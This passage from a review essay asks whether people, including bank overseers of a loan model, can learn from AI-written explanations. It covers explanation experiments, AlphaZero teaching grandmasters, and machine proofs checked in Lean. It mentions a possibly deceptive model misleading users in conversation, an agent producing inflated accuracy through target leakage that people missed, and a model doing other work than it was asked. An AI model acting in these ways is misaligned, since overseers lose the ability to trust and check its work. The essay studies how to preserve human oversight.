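The researchers then gave 144 people three short lessons. Forty learned only from feedback on their answers, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert instead. Afterwards, they all solved 15 problems without the explanations, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list.

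The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any kind of problem. Neither the machine's explanations nor the expert's reliably taught people more than feedback alone.

The expert's explanations did better only in analyses that the researchers had not planned. Among the 56 people who had done best on the first problem, those who read the expert's explanations did better on circuits than either of the other groups, by about one standard deviation. That is a large difference, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 people. The researchers also divided participants by reading time and problems by difficulty, and trying several divisions makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

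If the expert's advantage is real, length is a likely reason. The expert's advice on choosing a test takes 38 words, and it is to pick the test for which the smaller of the two groups is largest. The machine's version takes about 320 words, with the same rule in brackets halfway through. It also includes unnecessary new names for four tools, such as "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder". New terms slowed readers of the rules about aliens more than extra lines did.

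The two explanations may also differ in content. To work out which gates could be faulty, the expert starts with the gates that send all their power through the test point. The machine's version starts with the gates that receive all their power from that point, which seems to be backwards. Ai and colleagues checked this version and judged that it described the strategy correctly. If they were mistaken, the experiment partly compared a right explanation with a wrong one.

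### Law school questions with the explanation in view

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each, and the researchers chose the questions so that six suggestions were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 saw the suggestions either alone or with one kind of support.

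| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 60%, and only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than that. Their lead in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence that they were better at correcting the AI is weaker. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers, so correction rates of 47.5% and 36.2% amount to about 38 and 29 corrections. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which is probably a misprint. They also report comparisons between pairs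 of groups only for accuracy.

The "expert" explanations were also only partly written by experts. They came from an earlier study, whose researchers had shortened the explanations in a commercial LSAT guide to two sentences at most. The guide explained only the right answers, so those researchers wrote the explanations of the wrong answers themselves. ChatGPT-5, by contrast, wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options. Readers could compare these comments, which gave them some help in questioning its choice, much as the dual explanations gave readers a case against an answer.

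Other experiments suggest that the benefit is not general. Fernandes and colleagues tested far more people on similar law-test questions and found that summaries of the AI's reasoning did not raise scores. Cohen and colleagues found no benefit on visual puzzles, where people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one of these experiments, 27 students got 37.0% of puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident.

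### Does the timing of the test explain the difference?

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Ai and colleagues tested what people could do once the explanations were gone, while Cohen and colleagues tested decisions that students made while reading them. Machine-written explanations could help with a decision without teaching the reader much, as recommendations with explanations did in the nutrition experiments.

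This is probably part of the answer, but *StudentBench* suggests it is not all of it. Its students also took their final test without help, and those with AI tutors learned as much as those with human tutors. People can evidently learn enough from a machine to pass an unaided test, at least when it tutors them for an hour and adapts to their mistakes.

The two studies also compared the machine's explanations with different alternatives, so both results could be true even if the timing of the test made no difference. In the planned analysis by Ai and colleagues, the machine's explanations were no better than practice with feedback, but they were not reliably worse than the expert's. In the law-test study, they were better than a bare answer and better than shortened text from a guidebook.

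The contrast could be due to the explanations' length as easily as to their timing. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences per option, whereas the fault-finding explanations ran to hundreds of words. The studies also used different models and tasks. Separating these causes would require testing the same explanations both ways, which neither team did. For example, researchers could give the law-test students new questions after taking away the explanations and the AI's answers.

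### Asking follow-up questions

Being able to ask questions seems to help people understand an explanation that they could not understand by rereading it. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed 120 people images with highlights on the areas that had most influenced a model's label. Half then discussed an example in a chat window with a human expert whom they believed to be an AI. The others spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading about the same example.

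In the test, people had to pick the most accurate of three models, so guessing would be right a third of the time. All three models gave the same labels to the same five images, so people could tell them apart only by the highlighted areas. For example, a model that recognises a cat from its head and body is a better choice than one that relies on the background.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the test with 60 people and real chatbots. They trained one chatbot on conversations it had generated, after filtering out answers that were probably false. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, for the two highlighting methods both studies used.

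| What people did between the tests | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a human expert (2023) | +15 | +10 |
| Questioned the specially trained chatbot (2025) | +16 | +12 |
| Questioned an ordinary chatbot (2025) | +8 | +8 |
| Read alone (2023) | +3 | −2 |
| Read alone (2025) | −4 | +4 |

People gained about as much from the specially trained chatbot as from the human experts. This is the closest these studies come to comparing human and machine explanations of a model, but the comparison is rough. The participants came from separate experiments, and only five people in the 2025 study used each combination of chatbot and highlighting method. Three people who checked a sample of the chatbot's answers rated 80% to 87% of them as factually correct, depending on the kind of question.

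Questions can also show readers what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that decides whether to raise a customer's credit card limit. Those who wanted to know something the explanation did not cover often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Extra explanations, including those from an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. People might get the right answer from the new explanation but still believe what they had wrongly read into the old one.

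Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, and then shows them one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who each saw one of two kinds of explanation. One ranked the factors behind a single decision, and the other showed how the decision would change if one factor changed. After using the chatbot, people answered ten questions about new customers without it, though they could still see the explanations. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the right response was to say so.

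When an explanation could not answer a question, people without a chatbot recognised this only 28.7% of the time with the ranking and 16.4% of the time with the other explanation. The full chatbot raised these figures to 65.7% and 60.6%, and a simpler version that pointed out the gap without filling it raised them to 49.7% and 34.3%. The chatbots may have taught people to expect "cannot tell" as an answer, but people who used the full version also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they were not just choosing it every time.

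Some of the gain may have come from spending longer on the explanations. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes over the whole study, compared with ten for the group without one, and the researchers did not give that second group extra reading time. The chatbot also relied on notes the researchers had written about what each kind of explanation can and cannot show, and it got its figures by running the credit model, not from the language model's guesses. The bank's overseer would need a similar arrangement. If she asks whether high collateral would help an applicant outside the listed sectors, the answer is reliable only if the chatbot has checked the rule or run the loan model.

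Conversation may not be necessary if people have prepared answers to read. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people either a chatbot or a fixed list of questions and answers about a model that predicts bike rentals. They based the list on common questions from earlier trials. On a test without either aid, the chatbot group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and the list group 47%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues' readers had no such prepared answers, which may be why reading helped them so little.

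People also have to ask the questions. Xuan and colleagues required participants to ask at least five questions for each sample customer. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), where people could ask as many or as few questions as they liked, half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would give people the same facts, in about the same number of words, from an expert and from a language model, and test them again weeks later. None of the comparisons described here did all of this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments since 2023, lists one coding study of 69 people with a retention test after a week. Several others it lists tested people without AI only once.

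Two studies tested medical students some time after learning, but they compared whole methods of study rather than explanations alone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, 99 students used both methods. A month later, their average score was 61% of its initial level for AI-assisted study and 36% for traditional study. In a small randomised trial, *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students correctly answered 84% of later exam questions on cases they had studied with a chatbot and 75% on cases they had studied with their usual resources. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither study shows whether the AI's explanations were better, because the students may have spent their time differently or practised more with the AI.

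The loan rule would suit a proper test because the right answers are known. An expert and a language model would each write an explanation from the same list of facts, with the same word limit, and a third person would check both for errors. Readers would not know who wrote theirs, and another group would spend the same time practising on cases with feedback. Everyone would then decide new cases, first with the explanation in view, then without it, and again a month later. Many cases would need to combine low income with high collateral, since that combination tests the whole rule.

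The groups would also need to be bigger than in most existing studies. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people in each group to detect a medium-sized difference, while the law-test study had only 20. Some people would also drop out during a month's delay, so the groups would need to start larger.

Giving the explanations equal length and content would show whether the author matters, but it would also stop experts from choosing what to leave out, which may be one of their skills. A second version of the experiment should let the expert and the language model write as they normally would, because that is what an overseer would read.

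## Can experts learn what a machine knows and they do not?

In the experiments comparing human and machine explanations, some person already understood the subject and could have explained it. But in chess and mathematics, AI systems have found ideas that the best human experts did not have, so the experts have had to learn from the machine. One study tested this directly by teaching chess grandmasters. The rest of the evidence comes from proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 and what mathematicians managed to do with them.

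### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they wrote as a list of weights, *v*. The weighted sum of the activity measures how strongly a position shows the concept. To find a concept, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones its search had explored. They looked for weights such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻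 at every move, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity along a worse one. Many lists of weights satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero and removes irrelevant information. When the point of a plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

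- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

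The novelty filter is based on recorded games, so a concept could pass it and still be partly familiar to a grandmaster. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that one tactic in their main example, using a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, also occurs in human play.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They got no verbal explanation of any concept. In the first phase, each player chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and its main calculations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages, and the counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

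| Player | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the first positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn push, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster missed all four positions for this concept in the first phase and solved two of the four new ones in the third. Another concept favoured gaining space over winning back lost material. A player found AlphaZero's move for this concept in one of the early positions but rejected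 it in a later one.

All four players improved, but the gains were five, three, two and one puzzles. The positions in the third phase were different from those in the first, so they may have been easier. The study included a comparison with practice on ordinary positions for the artificial student but not for the grandmasters, so their improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The study ended with the third phase, so it does not show what the players remembered weeks later.

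The AlphaZero study is still a stricter test than many in this field, because the players had to predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions without seeing its answer. The scores may also understate what they learned, since in the third phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Few overseers could learn this way, though. Grandmasters can pick up an idea from four examples partly because they already know a huge number of positions.

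### A correct proof that specialists could not follow

Mathematicians had a much harder time with the first of the big AI proofs. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The models proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and drafted a 166-page manuscript.

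The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that readers could not tell which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, also found it very difficult to get any understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster called it "terribly written", though he had been competing with OpenAI to solve the problem. These are comments to a journalist, not results of a comprehension test, but all three knew the mathematics well and had two weeks to read the manuscript.

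Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris who often uses language models, sees the same fault in their writing generally. Idrissi (2026) complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that models explain the easy parts at length and mention the crucial step only in passing. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* offers a reason. Someone who has spent months on failed attempts knows which steps matter and writes with that in mind. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof.

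### How a computer can check what nobody understands

Few mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes theorem is wrong, because OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a theorem is an exact formal statement, and its proof is code that derives the statement from a few basic axioms. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. The check doesn't depend on why the author took a step or where the argument is going. A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true has to trust the kernel and the axioms and read the formal statement to check that it says what was intended, but she doesn't have to read the proof.

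Until recently, people usually understood a proof before a computer checked it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof checker Lean for help in 2020, because nobody else knew his area well enough to confirm one of his proofs. The check took half a year. Translating a single textbook page into a form the computer could check could take days or weeks. AI systems can now produce the formal proof, sometimes before any person has understood the argument.

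A successful Lean check covers only the code, and the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code passed the check. The claim is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is wrong.

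The same researchers found differences between OpenAI's paper and its code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order *m* by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. A second estimate differs in both its formula and the argument for it. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the two versions of the lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

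Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A specialist reading the paper to learn why the theorem holds therefore cannot assume that the computer has checked the proof written there. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out matching a particular paper to its code.

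### The Riemann hypothesis, released as code

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026. On 20 November he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that he had tried to generate one and got a document of over 250,000 pages. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called the page count a joke.

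The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full. It gives four reasons:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it.
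- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside programmers had written in other languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. One of them checked the 17 million lines in just over three minutes, and another program took about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

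Even Alpöge did not fully understand the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Claude had suggested important ideas for combining existing methods, some from outside his field. Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

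Other people then began to rewrite it. The table draws on MeteoWeb and on Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

| Date | Who | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | 17.4 million lines of code |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, with Claude | 76,000 lines, and a more readable version of about 300,000 |
| By about 30 November | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | The core argument in 15 steps |
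| By about 30 November | The rh-lean-roadmap project | A 1,687-page exposition |
| By about 30 November | Bartosz Naskręcki | A 1,155-page exposition |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz, University of California, Berkeley | A six-page note |

The two long expositions relied heavily on AI, and nobody has yet reviewed them in full. Rubinstein's 15 steps help a person follow the proof. One central idea is to build mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. A whole number can meet both conditions only if it is zero, and conflicts of this kind lead to the estimates the proof needs.

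Holtz, who used ChatGPT to help write her note, explains a different part. She defines a weighted sum over prime numbers, samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and proves that if its growth stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. A zero of the zeta function that violated the hypothesis would make the sum swing upwards past the limit. She leaves the hardest part, the proof that the sum stays within the limit, in the Lean code. A reader of the six pages can understand why the limit implies the hypothesis, but has to trust the computer that the limit holds.

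Shortening a proof does not always make it clearer. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof becomes easier to understand when someone rewrites it compactly in terms readers already know, but he accepts that size may not be the only criterion. Work by Sernau's team supports that doubt, since their readable version is about four times as long as their shortest one.

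### Proofs that specialists made their own

Some machine results have become understandable within weeks. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, including a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante.

The best-documented case is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Decades of work had barely improved on it, and many researchers assumed no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers that saves roughly 1%, before counting overheads, so the result matters for its idea rather than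 its speed.

Claude found the method. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model instead produced the new algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens without human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement, and they published their paper on 5 October.

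The problem reduces to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. If the tables have *N* rows and *D* columns, and about *N*²/√*D* entries are needed, calculating those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method calculates the whole result in slightly more than *N*² steps. The new algorithm follows this method but skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, which reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

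Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm but changed its presentation and numerical settings. They replaced the model's route from a related problem, finding triangles in a network, with connections that specialists already knew. They then derived a version that answers queries one at a time and used it to partly refute several related conjectures. As with Scholze, the computer check came after the paper was written, when Anthropic used a model to check the main results in Lean.

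Before Claude's result, they had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, so they had some of the penumbra that the Navier–Stokes readers lacked. They also used Claude to help with the writing and to check details, and they don't say how many hours the work took. Similarly, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song verified and simplified a machine-generated algorithm for spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight.

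### Deadlines

None of these cases gives a good reason to expect understanding on first reading. The readers who came to understand a proof did so by reorganising it and leaving out whatever did not matter to the argument. The evidence for how well they understood it is mostly their own judgment, and people often misjudge their own understanding. Alman and Vassilevska Williams provide better evidence, because they used the idea to derive new results. Nobody has tested whether any of these experts could reconstruct an argument months later without the text. Rewriting an argument would probably help them remember it, because it involves far more recall and reorganisation than rereading, but this is an inference from research on simpler material.

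Mathematicians can also wait. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it. The committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, Hindustan Times reported. A delay of several months would do little harm. A loan applicant cannot wait that long, and an overseer with hundreds of decisions a day cannot spend a week rewriting each explanation.

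She could still use a rewritten account of the model's general rule. If the same rule decides every application, one specialist could spend two weeks reducing a long technical report to the single sentence about income, collateral, sector and debt, which every overseer could then learn. The specialist would have to keep the conditions on sector and debt. But no specialist does this for a report on one unusual application, where an overseer is most likely to need help.

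Readers of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs also knew the theorems were true before they spent weeks understanding them, but the overseer reads an explanation to find out whether the decision is right. She could use a proof checker for this only if someone had first written down exactly what a right decision is, and banks seldom have such a definition.

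## What would it take for overseers to gain and keep understanding?

The bank can't give an overseer the weeks that mathematicians spent on a proof, but it can decide how she uses the minutes she has. Recent proposals differ on whether she should check, ask questions or practise recall.

### Making people check

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner tries to predict what people will remember from practising with an AI assistant. The theory covers a training exercise in which a person reads a claim and some evidence, and the assistant tells her whether the evidence supports the claim. She gives her own answer, then reads a correct explanation from another source, which names the rule that decides the case. One rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied, so a trial of a sports drink in trained athletes doesn't show that the drink helps people who never exercise.

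Trattner assumes that she learns a rule mainly by trying to apply it to the evidence before she reads the explanation. He calls this a check. The probability that she makes one is

*q* = *T* + (1 − *T*)*h*

Here *T* is 1 if nobody can answer correctly without making the check, and 0 if she can simply copy the assistant's answer. The probability that she checks by choice, *h*, falls if she thinks the assistant is reliable or if checking takes a lot of effort, and rises if she is confident in her own judgment. When *T* is 0, *q* equals *h*, but when *T* is 1, *q* is 1 whatever she thinks of the assistant.

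Each time an overseer checks an explanation, she adds a memory trace of weight 1 to the rule, even if she reaches the wrong answer. Reading an explanation without checking it adds a trace of much smaller weight, ε. Traces fade with time, but more slowly if she spreads out her practice. People stop checking an assistant that is always right, so it should teach them less than one that sometimes makes mistakes.

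Suppose the bank trains its overseers on 24 loan applications, the number of practice claims in Trattner's simulations, and ε is 0.15, the middle of the range he used. His simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right. An overseer who did the same would check about 3.8 explanations. The other 20.2 would add 0.15 each, or 3.0 in total, so her traces would have a combined weight of about 6.9.

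| Training | Share of cases checked | Checks | Total weight of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is always right, and people know it | 16% | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| People hear that it makes mistakes, but it makes none | 40% | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Assistant makes mistakes, and people know it | 57% | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| Task requires the check | 100% | 24.0 | 24.0 |

These totals leave out forgetting, so they exaggerate the differences in what people would remember. When Trattner simulated a test 90 days after practice, people whose task had required the check typically scored about six percentage points higher than people who had practised with an always-right assistant they could copy. The advantage was under four points for an assistant that made mistakes, and between two and three for one that people only believed to make mistakes.

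A warning has less effect partly because its influence fades as the overseer sees correct verdicts. If she is told that the assistant is right 80% of the time, she might give this statement as much weight as ten verdicts she has seen. After 24 correct verdicts, her estimate of its reliability would be (10 × 0.8 + 24) / (10 + 24), or 94%, and she would have much less reason to check.

All these numbers come from simulations whose parameter ranges Trattner chose himself, and nobody has yet tested the theory on people. The value of ε matters most. If reading an explanation taught as much as checking, ε would be 1 and every row of the table would total 24. Trattner accepts that a low ε is least plausible for novices, who learn well from studying worked examples.

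He also assumes that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. But someone who distrusts the assistant might examine the evidence more closely and learn more from each check. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart. In the simulations, doubling what people learn when they have doubts raised scores by less than one point if the task already required the check. Trattner calculates that ruling out a two-point difference would take about 530 people in each group. The bank doesn't have to wait for the answer, because requiring the check should help in either case.

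For the loan rule, a task that requires the check could start from an application the model refused. The applicant has a low income, high collateral, a business in a listed sector and too much debt. The overseer has to say which change would reverse the decision: more collateral, a move to another listed sector, a longer repayment period or a debt below the limit. She cannot get the answer just from knowing that the model refused the loan, so she has to apply the rule. This agrees with the experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people learned from an explanation when they had to work out the answer from it.

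Trattner excludes everyday oversight from his theory, because overseers at work often never find out whether the assistant was right. The bank could give overseers some of this feedback. It can run its model on any application, so it can always tell an overseer whether she predicted the model's decision correctly. Telling her whether the loan was a good idea may take years, because a borrower can take that long to default.

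### A model that teaches its user

The assistant in Trattner's exercise gives only a verdict. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach users about its own behaviour. In agentic interpretability, as they define it, the model offers help without being asked, explains itself over several turns of conversation, and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user in turn develops a better understanding of how the model behaves.

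In one of their imagined examples, a chess program explains an idea that human players lack. It works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone, and uses quizzes to find gaps. Researchers would test the teaching by asking the player to recognise the idea in new positions, which is a form of simulation test. The AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, gave grandmasters examples to learn from but no conversation, so adding conversation would be a natural next step.

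For the loan rule, the model might have an overseer predict what happens to a low-income applicant with high collateral. If she predicted that the applicant would get the loan, her answer would show that she had forgotten the conditions on sector and debt. Unlike a fixed report, the model could then respond with a case where one of them matters.

The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use one to mislead the user, so they think directly inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does. Every conversation is also different, which makes the method hard to evaluate and leaves coworkers with no shared material to discuss. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary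 that people can check and share.

Kim and colleagues report no experiment, so we don't know whether people would learn more this way or remember it for longer. People might also refuse to take part. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026) describe a mathematics tutor they designed for Chinese students preparing for a competitive high school entrance exam and tried with 12 of them over 12 days. Students short of time resisted being led through a problem by questions. They wanted to see the answer first, and used it to decide whether the explanation was worth reading or to find their own mistake. Feng and colleagues let them see the answer immediately and had the tutor save problems for later review. An overseer with a queue of loan applications would probably also resist being quizzed by a model.

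### What understanding costs during a task

People who take time to understand the work may finish less of it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), a study in which 20 professionals at a large technology company thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science task for 30 minutes. The participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that did not record who had left.

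When left to itself, the agent tended to invent a substitute for "this employee left" out of certain variables, then use the same variables to predict it. This serious mistake made the model appear more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 built one with this fault, and none of those 11 noticed it.

The researchers classified seven sessions as ending in understanding and 12 as ending in task completion. The seven people who gained understanding all either asked the agent questions or criticised and redirected its work. They finished only 23% of the task on average, compared with 74% for the other 12. Their work scored somewhat higher for validity, at 62% against 52%, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much. Five of the seven were experts in data science.

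The researchers classified all four sessions in which people criticised the agent's work during review as ending in understanding, compared with three of the six in which people asked questions. The four who criticised it were all experts. One of the three who asked questions and were counted as understanding was a designer with little data science experience, who spent the half hour asking about concepts, built almost nothing, and could not recall the specifics afterwards. The classification therefore describes how people worked more than what they took away.

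Ma and colleagues also scored people's answers to questions about the model they had built and its data. This more direct measure showed the same trade-off. The seven highest scorers had completed an average of 30% of the task, and the 11 lowest scorers an average of 76%. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading their output.

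Participants were poor judges of their own involvement. Before the task, seven of the 12 novices said they usually keep more control over an AI agent than they went on to keep, and none said they keep less. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap, but a bank that asks its overseers how closely they review the model's work should expect them to overstate it.

The trade-off might be weaker outside the laboratory. Job applicants once had several days for the same task, so the 30-minute limit forced people to choose between understanding the work and finishing it. The study also involved only 20 people from one company and tested their memory at the end of the session. Ma and colleagues note that lasting learning takes longer, and cite an estimate that people need about seven chances to practise an idea before they master it.

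### A time budget

By a rough calculation, an overseer would need about four hours to learn 20 explanations of 1,000 words each and keep them in memory. Reading them all once at 240 words a minute would take 83 minutes. To remember them, she would answer ten short questions about each one from memory, in six reviews at growing intervals, since spaced recall preserves more than rereading does. At eight seconds an answer, the 200 questions would take 160 minutes over the six reviews, about two-thirds of the 243-minute total.

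Eight seconds is realistic for simple questions, since Quantum Country's readers averaged eight to nine seconds. The other figures are assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

| Assumption changed | Reading (minutes) | Recall (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 160 | 243 |
| 120 words a minute instead of 240 | 167 | 160 | 327 |
| 500 words per explanation instead of 1,000 | 42 | 160 | 202 |
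| Five questions per explanation instead of ten | 83 | 80 | 163 |
| Three reviews instead of six | 83 | 80 | 163 |
| 30 seconds an answer instead of eight | 83 | 600 | 683 |
| Ten explanations instead of 20 | 42 | 80 | 122 |

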